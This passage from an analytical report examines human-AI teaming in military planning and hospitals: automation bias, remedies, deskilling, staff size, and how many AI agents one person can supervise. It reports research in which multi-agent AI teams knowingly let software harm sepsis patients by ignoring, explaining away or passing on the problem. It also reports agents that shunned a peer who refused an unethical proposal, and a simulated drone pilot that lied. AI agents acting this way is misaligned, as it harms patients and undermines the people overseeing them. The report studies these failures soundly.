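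Festor and colleagues found much better resistance to unsafe advice. Their physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting cases where they asked for a second opinion. But the unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had no time pressure, and they had written down their own dose before seeing the AI's. They also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but no more at its explanations or the patient's chart. They seem to have noticed that the dose was wrong without investigating why.

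The best controlled military evidence is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The paper compares them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who did the same task in 2022.

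In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. The estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for age, sex, skill in practice rounds and attitudes to AI. The difference is substantial, but it can't confidently be attributed to military training, because cadets are a selected group, they knew more about AI, and three eventful years separated the two surveys. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

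Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is the more common mistake. This figure is doubtful because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping a correct answer there is not aversion. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, and the analysis contains nearly that many (516).

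More important for a commander, cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was labelled as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. The researchers interpreted the effect of the testing label as well-calibrated trust, and paying attention to testing is sensible. But in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were trusting a description, and a supplier's brochure could have the same effect. Each cadet also worked alone, with no commander who had already endorsed the answer.

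### Four remedies and what they cost

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** If the planner marks a preferred route before seeing the AI's draft, any disagreement between the two becomes visible. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who judged first scored 82, a difference that could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Judging first took 57 seconds longer on cases of about eleven minutes, or 92 seconds longer among physicians who followed the instructions. Only the 92-second difference was statistically significant.

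This does not settle whether judging first protects people from bad advice, because the researchers did not deliberately make the AI wrong. They did find an unexpected danger. When physicians judged first and pasted their answers into the system, the AI partly repeated them. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A planning cell can avoid this by keeping its first judgements on paper while the system drafts, which also takes little time.

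**A named challenger** has the job of arguing against the favoured plan, so that objecting is a duty and not an act of disloyalty. Human challengers often don't believe what they are arguing, and they may still suffer socially for contradicting a powerful member. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI in this role. It put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", who discussed business decisions by chat for 20 minutes. In some discussions, an AI posted a counterargument every eight turns. With the AI, juniors were more satisfied with the outcome, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and felt less marginalised, but they felt no safer and sent no more messages. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier experiment with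 48 people, also found higher satisfaction.

In another version, juniors could send objections privately and the AI posted them as its own. Juniors' psychological safety fell by 1.4 points. They watched the seniors dismiss their ideas, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions matched the seniors' preferences. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether the challenges improved the decisions. An AI can usefully supply objections, but a person should present them, and the commander should have to answer them. In the experiment, the challenges took up part of a fixed discussion time. A cell could allow two minutes for them and rotate the role of challenger so that no one becomes known as the person who always objects.

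**Required reasons for accepting advice.** *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of requiring people to give reasons for accepting advice. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

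A source can therefore support an answer that is wrong. A planner who must give a reason will write "patrol report says bridge clear", which cites the report accurately, but the report is six hours out of date. The cell should ask for a fact that the system did not supply, or for the strongest evidence against the route. That might take a minute or two if the evidence is at hand, but this is a guess, and a unit should time it. The physicians had also all judged first, and that did not prevent these errors either.

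*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of displaying an AI's uncertainty to its users. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation contained a planted error in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light takes seconds to read, but three more models have to run before it appears.

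| Remedy | Tested against wrong advice? | Main result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Not deliberately | No clear gain over seeing the AI first | 57 to 92 seconds more per case |
| Named challenger | No, the tasks had no right answer | Juniors more satisfied but no safer | Part of a 20-minute discussion |
| Reasons for accepting | Yes, the AI's own errors | Apparent support made errors more persuasive | Perhaps one or two minutes |
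| Displayed uncertainty | Yes, planted errors | 7.6 points higher | Seconds to read |

Displaying uncertainty has the best evidence and takes people the least time, so a unit with money for only one remedy should probably start there. However, the models behind the light can all make the same mistake. If all three use the same old report, all three will classify the bridge as clear and the light will be green. The display should therefore also show the age of the oldest report next to the colour. Judging first is worth adding when people can do it while the system works. The challenger is best kept for irreversible decisions, such as sending the convoy or removing a breathing tube.

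None of these deals fully with rank. The easiest measure is for the commander or consultant to ask each junior by name and give their own opinion last. A dental assistant in *Exploring human factors that affect patient safety in dentistry* said that assistants usually stay quiet "unless asked directly". This is only one interview remark, but asking takes seconds. The question should also be specific. It is easy to stay silent when asked "Any objections?", but even the most junior person in the room can answer "What is the oldest report behind this route?" without accusing anyone.

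### Signs that people have stopped questioning

Overrides may fall to almost none, as with the planner who accepts every draft. Whether that is too few depends on the system's error rate. If a share e of drafts contains a serious error and people catch a share c of those errors, n drafts should produce at least n × e × c overrides on average. With 200 drafts, a 5 per cent error rate and people catching 80 per cent of the errors, that is eight overrides. People would then catch a serious error in 4 per cent of drafts, so if errors are independent, the chance of seeing no overrides is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. A count of zero should therefore prompt a test with planted errors. This applies even if the system has improved, because a review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with constantly accurate systems than with variable ones.

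A high override rate can mean that people are rejecting good advice. Chanda and colleagues separate this problem from accepting bad advice with two rates: how often people adopt correct advice after starting out wrong, and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. Among their physicians, the rates were about 64 and 65 per cent. A unit can calculate both in rehearsals, where it knows the right answers, as long as people record their first judgements.

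The other sign is that doubts first come up in the debrief. For example, someone says the bridge report never looked right, and two others agree. This may be hindsight, so members should note their doubts privately before they learn the result, with the time and the name of anyone they told. A doubt noted at 03:04 and told to nobody is a failure to speak up, even if the convoy crossed safely. The commander should then ask what made it hard to say and thank the person, even if the doubt was wrong. If others tease the first person who admits to a mistaken doubt, members will probably stop noting theirs.

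## Training the team and keeping its skills

People under pressure tend to do what they have practised, so teams may need to practise even questions that take seconds, such as asking a junior officer about the oldest report used to plan a route. For decades, airlines and hospitals have trained teams to question each other and pass on information, but most of that training predates AI.

### Team training before AI

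In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel but never got him to see how urgent it was, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed. Accidents like this led airlines to develop crew resource management, which teaches a crew to use everything its members know by having captains practise asking for doubts and the others practise stating them clearly.

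Hospitals adapted the idea. The best-known programme is TeamSTEPPS, which the US Department of Defense and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality released in 2006. It teaches communication, leadership, mutual support and monitoring the situation, largely through simple routines. In a check-back, the person who receives an order repeats it and the sender confirms it. Under the two-challenge rule, someone whose safety concern gets no answer must raise it again, then take it to someone more senior. On the Vincennes, the rule would have required the officer who suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight to say so again if nobody answered.

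Some of the best evidence comes from the US Veterans Affairs hospitals, which adapted crew resource management for surgery. According to Infection Control Today, staff learned to challenge each other over safety risks, hold a checklist-guided briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it, and step back and reassess when they noticed a warning sign. Neily, Mills and colleagues, in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared hospitals that had received the training with hospitals still waiting for it. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18 per cent at the 74 trained sites and by 7 per cent at the 34 untrained sites, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site. If mortality at the trained sites would have fallen by 7 per cent anyway, the training reduced it by about 12 per cent (0.82 / 0.93 = 0.88). However, the hospitals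 that trained first may have differed in other ways from those that waited.

Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016), in *Saving Lives*, pooled the research on team training in healthcare. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the analysis covered 129 studies and 23,018 participants, and training was associated with 15 per cent fewer deaths and 19 per cent fewer medical errors. The effects on trainees' reactions, learning, behaviour at work and results ranged from 0.37 to 0.89 standard deviations. The average trained person therefore does better than about 64 per cent of untrained people at the lower end of that range and about 81 per cent at the upper end.

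Teamwork training has stronger evidence for improving behaviour than for reducing deaths. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, which pooled controlled experiments from healthcare, aviation, the military and universities, found medium-sized gains in teamwork and performance after removing outliers. But a review of emergency departments, *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, found no study that directly measured mortality. A unit can still expect such training to help its people work together, but it needs other evidence to decide what to teach them about AI.

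### Thirty crews and a pilot that fails

Johnson and colleagues tested two kinds of training in the drone simulator at Arizona State University. Each of 30 crews had two participants, as navigator and photographer, and an experimenter who posed as a synthetic pilot. All the crews had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, with ten crews in each of three groups:

- Control crews learned their jobs and the usual exchange of messages about each target.
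- Coordination crews also learned what information each member had. In the practice mission, their pilot waited only 20 seconds, instead of 60, before sending or requesting information that was due.
- Calibration crews learned that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and needed persistence. In the practice mission it was slow to answer, and a researcher told them to resend the message because it might be malfunctioning.

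Every crew then flew five missions with the same standard pilot. The first went normally, and each of the other four contained two failures like those in the experiment described earlier. The failures included the cyber-attack in which the pilot lied, and an equipment failure that stopped the photographer from sending messages to the pilot. The table compares the two special kinds of training with the control.

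| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Messages pushed for each one pulled | Higher | No clear difference |
| Target efficiency | Higher | No clear difference |
| Pilot failures overcome | More | No clear difference |
| Equipment failures overcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" at the end | No clear difference | Higher |
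| Longer questionnaire on trust | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The coordination result is encouraging because the intervention was small. A pilot that asked for information 40 seconds sooner during one mission seems to have changed how its teammates wrote to each other for the next five. A supplier could build the same behaviour into a training mode at little cost. The evidence is modest, with ten crews per group. The analysis of target efficiency also appears to treat targets photographed by the same crew as independent results, although they are related, so the difference is less certain than a p-value of 0.007 would normally indicate.

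Johnson and colleagues conclude that the calibration training helped calibrate trust, but their measure can't establish that. The crews said they trusted the pilot about as much at the end as after the first mission, even though it had repeatedly misunderstood them and lied to them in between. That could be realistic trust in a flawed colleague, or it could be complacency. The coordination crews ended up trusting the pilot less than the calibration crews did, but they were the only ones to overcome clearly more of its failures than the control crews. Nobody else could fly the drone, so better judgement about when to rely on the pilot could hardly have improved the crews' results.

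Neither kind of training helped when equipment failed. Coordination training made the usual exchange faster, but to overcome the broken link, the photographer had to send messages through the navigator, which nobody had practised. Johnson and colleagues point to perturbation training, which deliberately disrupts a team's coordination during practice and has prepared all-human teams for new conditions. A planning cell could do this by cutting the chat link between the intelligence officer and the planner halfway through a rehearsal.

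### Teaching people to predict the system's mistakes

Trust calibration means relying on a system only as much as its reliability on the case at hand justifies. Telling people that a system makes mistakes may only make them more forgiving, or more suspicious of everything it produces. They need to learn which cases it gets wrong, and the trainer needs to check that they have.

One way is to use past cases with known answers. The trainee sees the case and the information that the system will receive, and writes down the probability that its output will be right. The trainer then reveals the output and the correct answer, and the two discuss what caused any error. The Brier score measures how good the predictions were,

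B = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A planner who writes 90 per cent scores 0.01 on that case if the system is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Suppose the drafting system is right on 95 per cent of routine routes and 60 per cent of unusual ones, such as those through an area with few recent reports. Of 200 drafts, 20 are for unusual routes.

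| Cases | Drafts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| Unusual | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 200 | 183 | 17 |

The supplier can truthfully advertise 91.5 per cent accuracy. A crew that knows only this figure would expect fewer than two errors among the 20 unusual drafts, but there are eight. If the planner has time to check 20 drafts thoroughly, a random selection will contain an average of 1.7 of the 17 errors, while the 20 unusual drafts contain eight. Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases, and drops to 77.5 per cent on a night when half the routes are unusual, although the system hasn't changed.

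An overall prediction score can hide the same problem. On the usual mix of cases, a planner who always writes 91.5 per cent will score about 0.078 on average. A planner who correctly writes 95 for routine cases and 60 for unusual ones will score 0.067, which is only slightly better. On the unusual cases alone, the first planner scores 0.34 and the second 0.24. Trainers should therefore use as many unusual cases as routine ones and report a separate score for each type. Even 20 unusual cases give only a rough idea of the system's reliability, because a system that is right 60 per cent of the time could easily get anywhere from 8 to 16 right.

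This exercise is a proposal. Johnson and colleagues showed crews a malfunction but did not ask them to predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues found, surprisingly, that team training was less effective in programmes with feedback. Those programmes may have differed in other ways, but a unit should still check whether people's predictions improve on new cases before making the exercise routine. It also has to check that people can recognise an unusual case beforehand. If stale reports look like fresh ones, the planner needs a better display before people train any further.

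### Giving the AI a part in the scenario

Hospitals rehearse emergencies with mannequins, often using AI to write the scenario or analyse how the staff performed. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that AI should also take part in the scenario, as it increasingly takes part in work on the ward.

In an exercise with a simulated AI, the briefing would cover the AI's role and known limits as well as the patient's condition. The simulated AI would have to be as slow, as vague about its uncertainty and as prone to particular errors as the real one, because staff who practise with an ideal assistant learn to expect one. Staff would practise asking it for information it does not provide unprompted and overriding it when it is wrong. In the debriefing, the instructor would ask how the team responded to the AI's errors and whether they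 used the rest of its advice.

For example, a team might treat a mannequin whose breathing tube is slowly blocking. The self-adjusting ventilator works harder to keep the oxygen level steady, and its display shows the rising effort. The instructor records when somebody first looks at the display, whom they tell, and whether the team clears the tube before the ventilator reaches its limit. In other runs, the ventilator should be right and the staff's first idea wrong. Otherwise, staff will learn that the machine always fails in the simulator, and may start rejecting good advice on the ward. Shaikh and Eppich also count rejecting good advice as a failure of trust.

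Shaikh and Eppich acknowledge that the standard rating scales for teamwork in surgery and emergencies were made for people working with people. An instructor can use them to score how well the nurse informed the doctor, but not whether the nurse was right to override the machine. There is also little evidence that good performance with a simulated AI carries over to a real ward, and they call for studies that follow trainees into practice. Their paper is an argument without new data. Their premise that people in teams with AI fall back on minimal, task-focused exchanges is also less settled than they suggest, because in one of the language-model experiments described earlier, people paired with an AI sent more messages than those paired with a person.

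### Do people lose the skills they stop using?

Training with the AI does not keep people able to work without it. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre because doctors were still getting used to the system.

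The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of this. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower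 rate than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks good in trials partly because doctors get worse without it, but a change in the patients would also lower detection rates both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost identical in the two periods.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the interpretation. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and give more attention to other things, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. That is a reasonable aim, but detection was lower on the AI-free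 days in Poland. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

A later trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

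| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the uncertainty for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

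The doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using the AI altogether, while those in the Polish study were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues think that any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the AI. People in a command post or ward that loses its AI in the middle of a shift are in the Polish doctors' position, because they have been relying on it until that moment and have no time to readjust.

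There seems to be no comparable study of military planners or intelligence officers. The nearest evidence is from aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying, as Budzyń and colleagues note in their reply. Drafting a plan is slower and more varied than flying by hand or spotting growths on a screen, so nobody knows how quickly a planner's skill would fade.

### A schedule for practising without the AI

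Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly working or running simulations with the AI switched off, and keeping separate records of performance with and without it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy wants its members to track detection rates before, during and after they adopt AI, and to consider withdrawing a system that does harm. Its guidance, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues), is based on expert opinion and a vote. Neither group says how often to practise, so the intervals below are a starting point. Practice is most frequent in the first three months because the fall seen in Poland appeared that quickly.

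| When | Planning cell | Intensive care ward | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Each planner drafts ten past routes by hand | Each person who may need to sets the ventilator's simple mode on a test lung | Time and errors, as a baseline |
| Weekly for three months, then every two weeks | Each planner drafts one past route by hand | One person on each shift sets the simple mode on a test lung | Time and errors against the baseline |
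| Monthly | Everyone predicts the system's success on 20 past cases, half of them unusual | The same, with recorded ventilator cases | Prediction scores for routine and unusual cases |
| Every three months | The system fails without warning during a rehearsal | The ventilator fails during a mannequin scenario | Time to recover, and who told whom |
| After every software update | Repeat the predictions with the new version | The same | Cases where the old predictions no longer hold |

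If drafting a route takes 40 minutes, each planner will spend about 22 hours drafting by hand in the first year. The ward should practise on test lungs and mannequins, because switching off a helpful machine could put a real patient at risk.

A small unit handles too few cases to detect skill loss from its results alone. It would need about 820 cases in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. The past routes should therefore contain planted problems, such as a bridge too weak for the trucks, so that each session tests whether the planner finds them. If a planner misses two planted problems in a row, or takes 50 per cent longer than at the start, the cell should return that planner to weekly practice and find out which step has become difficult.

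## Changing the size and shape of the staff

Practising by hand keeps planners able to work without AI, but only if the headquarters still employs them. Once a system drafts most of the routes, someone will ask how many people the staff needs.

### What a staff is for

No commander can absorb all the information in a large operation, including the state of friendly units, the terrain, supplies, and intelligence that changes by the hour. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that armies therefore give each section of a staff part of the information. The section turns it into a running estimate, a constantly updated judgement that the commander can use. A logistics section may hold hundreds of fuel figures, but the commander needs to know that the convoy has enough fuel to reach the bridge and return, but not to take the detour.

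Dividing the information creates more work, because the sections have to reconcile their estimates. A staff with n sections has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six sections have 15 possible links and nine have 36. Not every pair needs to talk, but each new specialty, such as cyber or space, adds to this work.

AI can now do much of the work between raw data and a decision. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, while people still select the targets. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes an experimental tool, COA-GPT, that is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Fewer people are then needed to collect and compare data, but someone still has to notice when estimates conflict, such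 as when the logistics estimate assumes an open bridge and the intelligence estimate does not.

### The case for and against a smaller staff

Richards and Arrington want to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They wrote after a two-week trial at Nellis in which software drafted options far faster than human planners. Under their plan, machines would take over data collection and briefing preparation first. Intelligence analysis and developing courses of action need more interpretation, so officers doing that work would move from writing the analysis to questioning it. In an intelligence section with six people who compile reports and four who judge them, most of the cuts would come from the six. Richards and Arrington think that giving every section an AI assistant without changing the organisation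 chart would waste the opportunity.

The best argument for a smaller staff is that it is more likely to survive. Drones and long-range weapons can find and hit a large command post, as Ukrainian forces have learned. A smaller staff needs less equipment, gives off fewer radio signals, and can spread out and move more easily. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) predicts smaller teams, citing experiments at Marine Corps University in which basic language models sped up staff estimates.

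Speed is a weaker argument, because a headquarters can work only as fast as its slowest necessary step. War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer* warns that uneven automation leaves interdependent teams working at very different speeds. For example, a planner who gets ten routes in a minute may still wait an hour for someone to confirm that there is enough fuel.

The main drawback of a smaller staff is lost redundancy. Suppose a headquarters has five essential jobs, each with one officer who is available 90 per cent of the time. All five jobs are covered only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). With two such officers for each job, coverage rises to 95 per cent (0.99⁵). This assumes that absences are independent, but a missile that hits the command post could kill both officers. The second officer is therefore more useful at another site, provided that the link between the sites holds.

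Expertise is also harder to replace than output. An enemy can feed the system decoys and false signals, and a headquarters with too few analysts may process them quickly without noticing the deception. Richards and Arrington accept this, so they would protect experienced officers. But those officers usually learned their judgement in the junior jobs that the plan would cut. Suppose a headquarters has twelve junior posts and eight senior ones, and officers spend three years in each. The junior posts supply four trained officers a year, and the senior posts need about 2.7. If the headquarters halves the junior posts, the supply falls to two a year, but the shortage appears only after the headquarters has counted the savings. Other units may supply some officers, but not if they all make the same cut.

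Some of the staff posts saved by using AI may also reappear as jobs supporting it. US Army Cyber Command trains AI agents for defined jobs, and each agent must qualify before a mission. According to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*, about ten people handle the agents' training and technical needs, and no agent may accept operational risk by itself.

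Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon test the idea in one pilot headquarters. This is sensible because the Nellis trial tested planning software, not a smaller staff. A useful pilot would cut the network, plant false reports and remove a section chief in the middle of an exercise. The headquarters should keep the displaced officers available until it has the results.

### How many agents one officer can supervise

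Span of control is the number of subordinates that one person can direct effectively. Researchers who study people operating several robots call the equivalent number fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper on simulated search robots, proposed

FO = AT / IT,

where AT is how long a robot stays usefully active after a command, and IT is how long the person spends dealing with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give another common version,

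FO = NT / IT + 1,

where NT, or neglect time, is how long the robot can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. The versions agree if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it, because AT then equals NT + IT. If the robot stands idle during that time, Olsen and Wood's figure is lower by one, because they count only active robots.

Suppose an AI agent works for 20 minutes before it needs an officer for four minutes. During those 20 minutes, the officer can attend to five other agents, so the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. However, six agents would keep the officer busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Four agents would keep the officer busy 67 per cent of the time, and five would do so 83 per cent of the time.

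Agents also have to wait when the officer is busy with another agent or has not noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

In a test of the idea, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Drones waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was dealing with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including these waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision aid. One aid highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is uncertain, but the long unnoticed waits suggest that designers should first make it obvious which agent needs help.

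The next table applies the formula to invented but plausible times, in minutes.

| Situation | NT | IT | WT | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 20 | 4 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary night | 20 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Busy night | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2.0 |
| More capable agents | 40 | 4 | 4 | 6.0 |
| More capable agents, with more work to review | 40 | 12 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Officer approves without reading | 20 | 1 | 1 | 11.0 |

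More capable agents do not increase the span of control if they produce proportionately more work to check. The formula also does not measure the quality of supervision, so an officer who approves work without reading it gets the best score. There is a realistic danger that officers will do this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

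Waiting time also depends on the number of agents, so a unit cannot measure it with three agents and use the result to justify six. With the waits included, the formula gives the number of agents at which, on average, one agent is waiting or being helped at any moment. Cummings and Mitchell call this number an upper limit, not a prediction.

The formula also assumes that the agents are identical and independent. But in a headquarters, news that the bridge is blocked sends the intelligence, route and fuel agents to the officer at the same time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that a question an agent could have answered itself may delay another agent's question that only a person can answer. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that both common models overestimate fan-out, and that the more people misjudge a robot's ability, the further their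 actual fan-out falls below the limit. For instance, an officer who checks a reliable agent every five minutes has less time for the others.

Software developers already supervise several agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom ran two to four coding agents at a time, most often three. In a separate test with 16 developers, a new dashboard and planning tool let people supervise about one more agent at peak and finish work 63 per cent faster, but did not significantly improve their sense of control. Three agents is therefore a reasonable starting point for an officer, who should take on a fourth only if he or she still catches planted errors.

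### When each agent does only its own part

An officer could avoid this limit by supervising one AI manager that directs the other agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement without a human supervisor in *Aligning AI Teams*. Their agents wrote software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 had sepsis, the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to sacrifice.

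Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave.

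Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member feels less obliged to act because others could. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it among bystanders in the 1960s. The agents in the teams tested the assembled software less often, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found something similar in simulated consulting firms. If an agent refused to help with an unethical proposal, the others stopped emailing that agent and carried on with the proposal.

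Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much of the sepsis gap this behaviour explains. The gap averaged 24 points across the models. It shrank by 84 per cent, to 4 points, once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Testing and discovery alone explained about 30 per cent of the gap, so failing to act on a known problem probably mattered more than failing to notice it. But the AI model that labelled the behaviour from transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

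The researchers then tried several changes to the teams.

| Change | Effect on safety in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Safety lead and written safety specification | Matched a single agent; 32 points above the unchanged team |
| Safety lead alone | 26 points higher, but uneven on two of the five models |
| Safety specification alone | 15 points higher, with inconsistent results |
| Group chat | Partial improvement on two models |
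| Review by other agents or the manager, including safety reviews | No reliable improvement |
| Telling every coding agent that it is responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Sending all safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |

One of the eight coding agents was the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and permitted to change any file. The combination seems to matter. When every agent was responsible, none had a special duty to check the whole system, and a manager who received concerns could read the files but not edit them. The specification, by contrast, apparently made agents' individual decisions more cautious but did not make them test more.

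Using the lead and the specification together was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, although it closed only part of the gap on Opus 4.6. All the models were Anthropic's, and in every task safety conflicted with another goal. A team whose goals do not conflict may have a much smaller problem.

### One assistant each, or one for everybody

Giving every section its own assistant creates another difficulty, because the sections want different things. The intelligence officer may want the drone over the bridge while the operations officer wants it over the convoy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with giving everyone a single coordinator agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message each other.

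| What the users shared | Separate agents | One coordinator | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Time to add software changes before a deadline | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | Knowing the priority order |
| A full clinic calendar | 71% of urgent cases handled | 84% | Instructions to book a visit that day |
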